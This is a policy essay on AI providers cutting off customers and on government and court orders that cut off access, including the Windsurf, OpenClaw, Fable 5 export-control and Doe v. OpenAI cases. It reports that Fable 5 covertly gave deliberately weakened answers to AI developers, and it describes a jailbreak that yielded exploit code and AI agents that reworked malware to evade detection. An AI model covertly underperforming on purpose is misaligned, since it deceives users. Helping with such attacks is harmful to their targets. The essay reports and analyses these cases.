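In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its supply of Claude to Windsurf, a start-up that makes an AI coding tool. The cutoff was deliberate, so an auditor checking for mistakes would have found none. One of Anthropic's founders explained the decision at a conference two days after the news came out.

### Windsurf's five days

Windsurf's app ran on other companies' models, with Anthropic's Claude as the default. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) write in *AI Neutrality* that by April 2025 the start-up was earning about $100 million a year and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for $3 billion. On 5 May the press reported that the two companies had reached a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose access within five days.

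Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf published before Cognition bought the company, reports that Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity Windsurf bought directly from it for three Claude models. Windsurf also bought Claude through other hosting companies, but they couldn't supply enough at such short notice. Windsurf stopped offering the models to free and trial users unless they brought their own API key, warned of possible short-term shortages, and cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Some users left for competitors.

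Anthropic gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. A spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also mentioned limited computing power, but he confirmed that the main reason was OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

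The evidence favours the second reason. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and its users could still reach Claude with keys bought directly from Anthropic, which also uses computing power. OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Cognition bought the rest of the company in mid-July, and on 16 July Windsurf's paying users got direct access to a newer Claude model. Anthropic may have found more capacity in those six weeks, but the timing fits the change of owner better.

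Anthropic also had its own coding tool to protect, Claude Code, which competes with Windsurf. Kaplan didn't give that as a reason, but other start-ups that depend on Claude could still conclude that they might lose their supplier if they succeed.

### OpenAI loses Claude

Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude on 1 August 2025, accusing the company of breaking its terms of service. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code for internal testing before the release of GPT-5, and that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to develop competing products with its models. OpenAI replied that it was doing industry-standard benchmarking and safety work (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

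An outside reviewer could have examined the logs to see what OpenAI's engineers did. But the rule against building a competing product is hard to apply, because any careful comparison with Claude could help OpenAI improve its own model. If such comparisons break the rule, rivals can't test each other's models for safety without permission.

In January 2026 Anthropic reportedly restricted xAI's use of Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic's customer was Cursor, so Anthropic was choosing which of Cursor's customers could use the model.

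### Outside tools on a flat-rate plan

The 2026 disputes over OpenClaw and other third-party agent tools began over pricing. Claude subscriptions charge a flat fee of up to $200 a month, with usage limits. Anthropic designed those plans for people typing questions, but an agent can work all day.

Late on Friday 3 April, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would no longer cover the use of Claude in OpenClaw and similar tools. The rule took effect the next day. People could still use Claude in these tools if they paid by usage, so they mainly lost subscription pricing (Axios, *The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026). Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit equal to their monthly fee and discounts of up to 30% on extra usage.

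The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) estimates that one agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of Claude at API prices. That must be an extreme case, since the same article says the API price of heavy users' usage was a little over five times what they paid. API prices also include Anthropic's profit, but a company still can't sell $1,000 of service for $200 indefinitely.

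Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had joined OpenAI in February, suspected another motive. He accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own tool and then locking out open source. Anthropic's own Claude Code stayed on the flat-rate plan. According to VentureBeat (2026), Anthropic's explanation was that its tools save computing by reusing text that Claude has already processed, and that many outside tools did this badly.

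In May Anthropic announced that subscribers could use outside agents again, but only with a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200. It paused the change on 15 June. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), outside apps still draw on ordinary subscription limits. Yet Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids developers to route requests through their users' subscriptions, and reserves the right to enforce this "without prior notice". A subscriber who read only the first page could reasonably connect a tool whose developer is breaking this rule.

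Google handled the same problem more harshly in February, when it cut off people who had used Antigravity logins with OpenClaw. In *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, a thread on Google's forum, a customer complained that Google had sent no warning and kept charging for the disabled service. Others defended Google, arguing that its terms clearly reserved subscriptions for official tools. PiunikaWeb reports that when Google restored everyone's access on 27 February, it kept the rule but named OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code as forbidden in its FAQ. Publishing that list before the bans would have prevented many of them.

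Steinberger called Google's approach "draconian" and said that Anthropic at least got in touch about problems (Business Today, 2026). Varun Mohan, the executive who defended Google's approach, ran Windsurf when Anthropic cut it off.

### What a reviewer could say

An appeal works when the company has misunderstood something. Anthropic acted because OpenAI might buy Windsurf, and the two companies were in fact negotiating. Windsurf would not have corrected any mistake by pointing out that the purchase hadn't happened yet. It also couldn't have explained an innocent purpose, as Marta, the imaginary nurse, could, because Anthropic wasn't objecting to anything Windsurf had asked Claude to do.

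An employee hearing Windsurf's appeal would have checked whether Anthropic was allowed to stop selling to a customer. If the contract let Anthropic do so for any reason, the appeal would have failed quickly. A more senior or outside reviewer with only the contract to apply would have reached the same answer.

An appeal could help someone whom Google had wrongly accused of using OpenClaw, but not someone who had used it and thought Google should allow it. To challenge a business decision, a customer needs a rule that the provider didn't write or a promise that it can't easily withdraw.

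### The Vanderbilt proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan want the US Congress to write such a rule. Their paper, published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, includes a sample statute and borrows from net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company shouldn't favour some websites over others.

The main clause would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers. It would cover prices, access, speed, usage limits, reliability and which model versions a customer can get. It would apply even when the favoured customer is the provider's own product or a company it has invested in. Providers could still charge more for faster service, as long as the tiers weren't a way to discriminate.

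Other clauses would forbid providers to:

- give scarce computing power to their affiliates first
- charge customers for switching to another model
- use private information about a customer's app to compete with it
- bundle a model with a product that isn't needed to supply it

Providers would also have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service.

The paper leaves open who would enforce the rules. Congress could choose the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission or another agency, and could also let state attorneys general and private parties sue. Private suits matter most to a start-up with five days' notice, because it needs a court to restore its access quickly and could easily go out of business before an agency finished investigating.

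Ramzanali and Rajan's rule might not have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, though they write that it would have. Their sample text doesn't define "similarly situated", and Anthropic would argue that a start-up about to join its main competitor is in a different situation from an independent one. Congress could settle the point by stating that a customer's owner, or likely owner, is not a reason to treat the customer differently.

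The draft is too broad in other places. It sets no minimum size for providers, so it would bind a five-person company with one small model as well as Anthropic, which received 40% of business spending on model APIs in 2025. The clause on bundles, read literally, could stop a provider from including a coding tool in a chatbot subscription.

Whether customers need this protection depends on how easily they can change suppliers. Windsurf could offer Gemini within days, and some economists expect competition between models to limit any leading company's power. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a company that leads for only a few months can still ruin a start-up in that time. Their argument seems right where customers insist on one model, as many programmers did with Claude, but weaker where several models would do.

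### Capacity, prices and copying

Providers can reply that they can't promise equal service when they don't have enough computers to serve everyone and have to turn some customers away. Anthropic had this problem in 2026. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the company struggled with capacity for months and doubled Claude Code's usage limits when it announced a large new supply.

Anthropic doesn't have to choose which customers to limit based on who owns them. It could have limited every coding company to a share of its past use, or raised the price for all of them. Similarly, if outside tools cost more to serve on flat-rate plans because they reprocess text, Anthropic could charge for the extra processing. Users of a tool as efficient as Claude Code would then pay the same as Claude Code users.

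Intellectual property is harder to protect by such neutral means. A rival can use a model's answers as training data, and a provider may not be able to tell this from ordinary heavy use. A neutrality law should therefore let providers forbid training on their output and cut off customers who do it. In the Windsurf case, Anthropic could have asked for a promise that no Claude output would reach OpenAI, and for the right to inspect the records. It would have relied on a rival's word, but it would have had a contract to enforce.

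### Could safety become a pretext?

Most refusals on safety grounds wouldn't need an exception from a neutrality law. A provider that won't help anyone enhance a virus isn't discriminating, and neither is one that helps only verified laboratories, since an anonymous account isn't in a similar situation. A provider would need the exception if it singled out a customer similar to others it still served.

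The Vanderbilt draft has exceptions for companies controlled by foreign adversaries, sanctions lists and other legal duties, and malicious, fraudulent or illegal activity and security incidents. The last exception needs redrafting because it says the law doesn't require providers to protect against malicious activity. The drafters presumably meant that providers may refuse service to protect against it.

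Suppose Kaplan had said that Windsurf's safeguards against malware were too weak. A regulator could test that claim by asking whether Anthropic had raised the problem before the news about OpenAI, held other coding tools to the same standard, and given Windsurf time to fix it. If Anthropic had done none of these, safety was probably a pretext. The provider should have to supply the evidence, because the customer has no access to it. In an emergency, the provider could suspend access first and justify the suspension within days.

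In June 2026, limits on Claude Fable 5 raised the question of whether Anthropic was restricting competition in the name of safety. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to people doing advanced AI development, without telling them. Anthropic disclosed the practice in a 319-page document and estimated that it affected 0.03% of traffic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

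An Anthropic spokesperson said the limits were meant to stop foreign adversaries from creating serious security risks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in 卜's *“不作死就不会死”，硅谷开始反Anthropic，Claude产品被强令封杀* (2026). But the limits also affected American researchers. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for the same work. Anthropic might answer that it trusts its own precautions more than other people's. That may be true, but any rival could say the same, so a regulator should want independent evidence.

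Anthropic apologised for hiding the limits but kept them. It now openly sends flagged requests to an older model and gives API customers a reason, according to Fortune (2026). Customers can therefore compare their experiences and find out whether the company treats some differently from others.

### What a contract can promise

A business can ask for protection in its contract without waiting for Congress to act. On his site Terms.Law, the California lawyer Sergei Tokmakov recommends that customers define the service by what it does instead of by the name of a model. A supplier that has promised "text generation" of a stated quality then has to provide a substitute if one model becomes unavailable. Tokmakov also recommends a right to export data even after a suspension, paid help with moving to another supplier, and a right to leave with a refund after a set number of days without service,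 whatever the cause.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard contract for business customers, give much less.

| Protection | What a careful customer would want | What Anthropic's standard terms give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Enough time to move to another model | 30 days if Anthropic ends the contract for its own convenience |
| A chance to cure | Time to fix a breach before losing access | 30 days before termination, with details of the breach, but Anthropic can suspend access in the meantime |
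| Grounds for immediate suspension | A short list of urgent dangers | Risks to the service, suspected violations, legal bans, loss of a supplier, or a material rise in cost |
| Portable data | Export in a usable format, even during a suspension | The customer owns its prompts and Claude's answers, but gets no promise of export |
| Transition help | Assistance at an agreed price | None |
| Compensation | A refund for lost service, and some liability | None for the effects of a suspension |

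The suspension clause weakens much of the protection in the rest of the contract. Anthropic has to give 30 days' notice to end a contract, but it can suspend a customer at once if it reasonably believes that the customer is building a competing product, or that serving it would cost materially more. It promises only "reasonable efforts" to give written notice of a suspension. A customer that disagrees must first try to settle informally for 45 days and then go to arbitration, although it can also seek equitable relief, such as an order to restore access.

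Windsurf received less than a week's notice, which looks like a breach of the 30-day promise, but that depends on what Windsurf's contract said in 2025. Anthropic also withdrew capacity for particular models, which may not count as ending the contract.

In a 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promised to notify business customers if an update materially reduced what the service could do. Customers then had five business days to decide whether to end the contract on 30 days' notice, but leaving would not give them a working product.

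Large customers can try to negotiate better terms, but a start-up that signs up online gets the standard ones. Anthropic's consumer terms give subscribers with personal plans no notice period. Small customers can protect themselves by keeping their prompts and records outside the provider's services. In the same Google forum thread, one person who had tried OpenClaw wrote that Google froze all their cloud projects, including the backups.

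Business customers can also buy the same model from more than one seller. Claude is available through Amazon and Google as well as from Anthropic, and Windsurf was less disrupted because it had capacity elsewhere. A company that has promised AI features to its own customers should check those promises too. If Anthropic can suspend the company without liability, but the company's customers can sue over the missing feature, the company will have to cover the loss itself.

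## Cutoffs ordered by governments and courts

Anthropic's standard business contract lets it suspend a customer at once if the law prohibits it from providing the service. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's two most powerful models three days after their release, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone.

When a government or court orders a provider to cut off a user, the provider's own appeal form is of little use. Staff can fix a mistake in how they applied the order, such as banning the wrong John Smith, but they can't restore access for someone the order covers. That person has to persuade the government or court that issued the order, which may never have contacted them.

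The US Constitution binds governments and courts, so American users have a protection against an order that they don't have against a provider's ordinary ban. To use it, they have to go to court and show standing, meaning that the order harmed them in a way the court can remedy. Foreigners abroad, the main target of the June order, generally can't rely on the Constitution.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

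Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against helping hackers, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched both models off for all users. Its other models stayed available.

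The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute to see when it would stop working. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model stopped working at 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. The error message suggested an older model and linked to Anthropic's public statement. Providers give many of the people they ban individually a less informative notice.

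The cutoff affected far more people than the government had targeted. Americans lost access to the models too. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check for indirect use as well, by finding every internal tool that might pass a foreign employee's request to either model.

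### The reasons the government gave

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The company understood it to be a jailbreak and said it had received only verbal evidence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

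David Sacks, a former White House adviser, made much of the public case for the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after spending hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

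Anthropic answered that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later found that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, attackers could get elsewhere whatever they lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

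Still, the government had some reason to worry. Kahn (2026) writes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had called its first Mythos model too dangerous to release broadly and had cited Fable 5's safeguards when promoting it. An official who heard that those safeguards had failed could reasonably want to act before the weekend.

The official should then have written down the evidence. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, when asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis. Kessler confirmed that the order had no interagency review and said it didn't need one. According to Anthropic,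 CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were extremely strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, but a written finding would have shown whether CAISI thought in June that these did.

It would also have helped people judge the government's motives. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Dean Ball, who once advised the administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Test results might change the mind of an official who had overestimated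 a jailbreak, but they wouldn't persuade one who wanted to punish the company.

### Is using a model an export?

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs an export licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used such letters, which it doesn't publish, to limit sales of chip technology to China.

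The Commerce Department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of regulation odd, because the regulation concerns users from specific countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the order covered all foreigners.

The bigger doubt is whether using a hosted model counts as receiving an export. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

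Commerce could argue that some answers are controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking those answers more easily than blocking all requests from foreigners, including harmless ones such as a request for a recipe. Commerce could also argue that a rival with enough answers can use them to train an imitation of the model. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules on releases inside the country exclude ordinary finished software, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

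Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was plausible on its face. But he noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which legislators would hardly have needed if existing law clearly covered such access. The government's case seems strong for the weights, which only some employees can access, and weak for ordinary users.

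### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic could apply for a licence through a government website, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, an article in Cyber Security News. The order had no expiry date, and violating it could bring criminal penalties. Anthropic complied, objected in public and negotiated.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government over the order on 23 June. The company has Canadian developers who work from Canada, and it called the harm to its business "existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export law. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

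The suit would have been difficult to win. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. So a challenger generally has to show that the agency exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is much harder than showing that it acted on poor evidence.

Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the suit had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge decided that question, because the models came back and Legion dropped its case. A government can thus avoid a ruling by restoring access, as a provider can by restoring an account once its user sues.

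Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's measures in court. A federal judge temporarily blocked the "supply chain risk" label and Trump's instruction to agencies, and in August called the measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A narrower case was still pending in Washington. Judges are therefore willing to examine national security claims against an AI company. But the August ruling came more than five months after the Pentagon's decision, so only the temporary block could have helped a customer in Legion's position.

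### The terms of the return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. According to the Atlantic Council, the letter lifting the controls also recorded a commitment to report malicious activity and limited Mythos 5 to approved American organisations.

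Some of these promises may make the models safer, but Anthropic made them while its main new product was off the market under an order with no end date. Other companies can't tell what they would have to offer in the same position. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The R Street Institute points out that an executive order issued ten days before the shutdown had ruled out mandatory licensing of advanced models.

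The government also informally asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A customer denied access because of a request has even less to challenge, since there may be no order for a court to strike down.

### Doe v. OpenAI

In April 2026 a California court ordered OpenAI to keep a man off ChatGPT. His former girlfriend, suing as Jane Doe, said he had used it to stalk her.

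Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed for Doe on 9 April, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man's belief that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. It also alleges that he used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about Doe, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues, and that he left her threatening voicemails and used ChatGPT to encode a death threat. In January police arrested him on four felony counts, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial but ordered his release on 8 April because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility. Doe had not seen his chat logs and relied largely on what he had sent her.

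OpenAI suspended the account after Doe's lawyers contacted the company. On 13 April the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May about a longer injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI also had to give the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. In *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), her lawyers had asked for more, including that OpenAI warn Doe if he tried to regain access.

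The judge heard from Doe's side and from OpenAI. The man was not a party to the case, so he lost his access and the privacy of his chats at a hearing where nobody represented him. OpenAI did raise his rights, arguing that blocking someone from ChatGPT for every purpose was too broad. It cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a similarly broad state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. But OpenAI was a poor substitute for his own lawyer, because Doe was suing it for having let the man use ChatGPT, which gave it good reason not to fight hard for his return.

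The law professor Eugene Volokh criticised the procedure in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*. He wrote that OpenAI can ban someone without raising a First Amendment problem, but that a court restricts that person's speech if it orders the ban. He accepted that an emergency order might be justified, especially if a court had found that the user had committed a crime and was seriously ill, but he objected to imposing one when the user had no hearing. Volokh's research assistant, who followed the hearing, reported that the judge did not discuss how the order affected the man's rights.

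Doe's lawyers cited a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violent plans. Volokh guessed from the exhibits that it was about the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women deprives fetuses of oxygen, which would make it evidence of a delusion rather than a plan to kill. The man's own lawyer might have raised this point. Another title, "Violence list expansion", would still need explaining.

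An immediate order was defensible, since Doe's life was at risk and the user stood to lose only access to a chatbot. But three weeks is a long time to wait for a first hearing. The court could have had someone notify him, appointed a lawyer and heard his side within a few days while the account stayed closed.

### The ban OpenAI had already reversed

OpenAI had banned the same man eight months earlier. On 28 August 2025 it told him that it had found activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal that day "after carefully reviewing" his account and said it would consider no more. The next day it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and apologised. Doe knows of these emails because he copied her on them. She alleges that a member of the safety team decided to restore his access.

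In November Doe reported him to OpenAI and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling". She says she heard nothing more, and his threats continued until his arrest.

If what she says is true, restoring his access did far more harm than a mistaken ban on a harmless user normally would. The reviewer may still have been right about the original accusation, because a man with elaborate theories about suffocation could set off a weapons classifier without planning to build a weapon. But a reviewer who checks only whether the flag was correct can miss a different danger in the same account, in this case the reports about Doe.

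OpenAI had a better opportunity in November, when it had a named victim, a previous ban, and emails in which the man told its safety team that he was writing 215 scientific papers so fast that he could not read them. People who report abuse need some of the same things as people who appeal bans, above all a reviewer who looks at the whole case and a reply explaining what the company did.

### What the EU's AI Act would require

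The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power much like the one Washington used, but with more procedure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce Article 93, which lets it tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task). Its AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding in a formal decision.

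Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights set out in an earlier EU regulation on product safety checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it and by when. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an emergency, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The provider can also ask the EU's courts to annul the decision.

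A Commission that believed Sacks's account of the jailbreak would probably have used the emergency exception, so Anthropic might not have got its ten days. It would still have got written grounds and a hearing afterwards.

These rights belong to the provider, not to its users. A customer challenging a decision addressed to Anthropic would normally have to show that the decision concerned it "directly and individually". EU courts interpret that phrase strictly, so one subscriber among millions would almost certainly fail. Legion might therefore have had even more trouble getting a court to hear its case in Europe.

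| | US export-control letter | Order in *Doe v. OpenAI* | Restriction under the EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounds | Legal provisions, but no details of the threat | Doe's allegations, in public court filings | Exact grounds required |
| Who gets a hearing first | Nobody, though officials had talked to Anthropic | Doe and OpenAI | The provider, except in an emergency |
| Expiry | None | 6 May hearing | None required |
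| How to challenge it | Licence application or a difficult lawsuit | Hearing after three weeks | Lawsuit by the provider in the EU courts |
| Users' role | None, unless they sue | None for the banned user | None in the Commission's procedure |

### Safeguards for the next order

The Atlantic Council proposes that Congress require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before the government can suspend a widely used model. CAISI would assess the danger, and the export-control bureau could act only on CAISI's finding. Congressional committees would see the finding within 48 hours, the company could appeal, and the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. The criteria would be public. A proposal in War on the Rocks goes further and would create a new agency to review the security of advanced models.

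A written finding would have mattered most in June, because Anthropic could have answered it with its tests of weaker models. The time limit would have mattered much less, since the government lifted the controls after 18 days anyway. An order issued without a hearing should lapse sooner, perhaps after a week, unless a judge extends it. A week would give CAISI time to run the same prompts on several models.

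Criteria for such findings could draw on the scale Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. The companies shouldn't have final say over a test for restricting their own products, but a government could adopt the four measures and set the thresholds itself.

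Orders should also be as narrow as the danger allows. The government was worried about hacking, and the eventual fix was a classifier that blocked one technique. Commerce could have told Anthropic to block security-related requests on Fable 5 until the fix was ready, and left people free to use it for translation. The order as written even covered foreign researchers at Anthropic, some of whom the company might have needed to work on the fix.

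Sorting users by nationality is another way to narrow an order, and providers are getting better at it. By October Anthropic was asking some users for passports. If it had known everyone's nationality in June, Americans could have kept both models. But every user would have had to hand over identity documents, and foreigners with no connection to the threat would still have lost access.

A cutoff for one dangerous person is harder to narrow. A court could forbid a man to write about his victim, but OpenAI would struggle to enforce that in private chats. A complete suspension is easier to carry out, though he could open an account with another company's chatbot the same day. The court could at least let him have copies of harmless files.

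Whether a government or a court orders a cutoff, the provider should tell affected users which authority ordered it, what law that authority cited, and where they can challenge the order. If telling them would defeat the order's purpose, as when police are about to arrest someone, a judge could let the provider delay the notice for a fixed period.

The public should be able to find out about these orders too. People learned about the Fable 5 order the same day because Anthropic announced it. OpenAI's transparency page counts government requests for users' data, but providers should count orders to cut people off separately. For each order, a provider could list the issuing authority, the legal basis, the number of accounts affected, how long the cutoff lasted and whether the company contested it. The number of orders alone would be misleading, since the order in *Doe* affected one man and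 the June order affected every user of two models.

Some cutoff orders will be secret. American companies already use broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, to report how many secret national security demands for data they receive, and they could do the same for cutoffs. They should also count informal requests, such as the one OpenAI received about GPT-5.6. Otherwise officials could keep a cutoff out of the figures by requesting it informally instead of issuing an order.

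## Whether fair procedures weaken safety

A provider that gives reasons, hears appeals and lets outsiders check its work will stop some dangerous users later than it could have and let a few of them back in. The amount of harm this does depends on the kind of abuse, so a provider can avoid most of it by using different procedures for different kinds of cutoff.

### The safety objections

Delay is the most obvious danger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and demands money not to leak it. In one case, the attackers went from a stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If Anthropic had to give such users two days to reply before banning them, they could complete the attack before the deadline. Delay also matters for slower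 crimes. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts behind a fake dating service that probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. If the figure were 300, a two-day wait would mean 20 more victims.

Offenders who are told why they were banned can learn what to change. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and kept rebuilding it until the products could not detect it. Such a group could use ban notices in the same way, by getting accounts banned on purpose and having an agent work out from each explanation how the account was detected. Some operators already study enforcement closely. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people running a covert campaign from China who analysed Facebook's systems and planned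 backup accounts.

Appeals give dangerous users a chance to regain access by deceiving reviewers, and some of these users are professional scammers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network whose fake investment groups were banned by WhatsApp. The scammers then told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups. Dishonest users may also have genuine documents to support their appeals. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. A reviewer who saw receipts for those payments could easily mistake the attacker for an honest security researcher.

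Reviewing appeals also takes time from people who could be looking for the next attack. A provider can hire more staff for ordinary appeals, but it can't easily find more people who know malware or virology.

The staffing problem is probably manageable, because only a few appeals need those experts. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. If all 832 users had appealed and each case had taken a specialist a day, the work would have occupied about four specialists for a year. The 832 accounts are a subset of Anthropic's bans, but ten times as many cases would still need only about 40 specialists.

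The objection that giving reasons could expose detection methods is also manageable, because a provider can name the offence in a notice, as it does in a published rule, without describing how it detects it. An operator already knows from the ban that the provider noticed something.

The objections about delay and mistaken restorations are harder to answer, because they depend on how much a ban achieves in the first place.

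### What bans achieve and who comes back

By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and publicly reported more than 40 networks in under two years. Its models had refused openly malicious requests from the hackers in that month's report. Much of the activity was in what OpenAI calls a "gray zone", such as translating text or fixing code, which can be innocent or malicious depending on the context. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given these hackers any new capability, so banning them mostly took away a convenience.

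Anthropic's cases from 2026 are more serious. In one, AI agents did nearly all the work of a theft that affected about 200 customers of a software company. Both companies chose which cases to publish, so the reports don't measure a trend. Still, they suggest providers should now assume that leaving an attacker's account open for two days could do serious harm.

Many banned users come back. OpenAI disrupted a Russian influence operation called Stop News in 2024, then had to ban another set of accounts that were trying to continue it. By then, the operators were making fewer images with ChatGPT and had started using it to write prompts for other companies' video tools. The operation still had little success, and its main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025.

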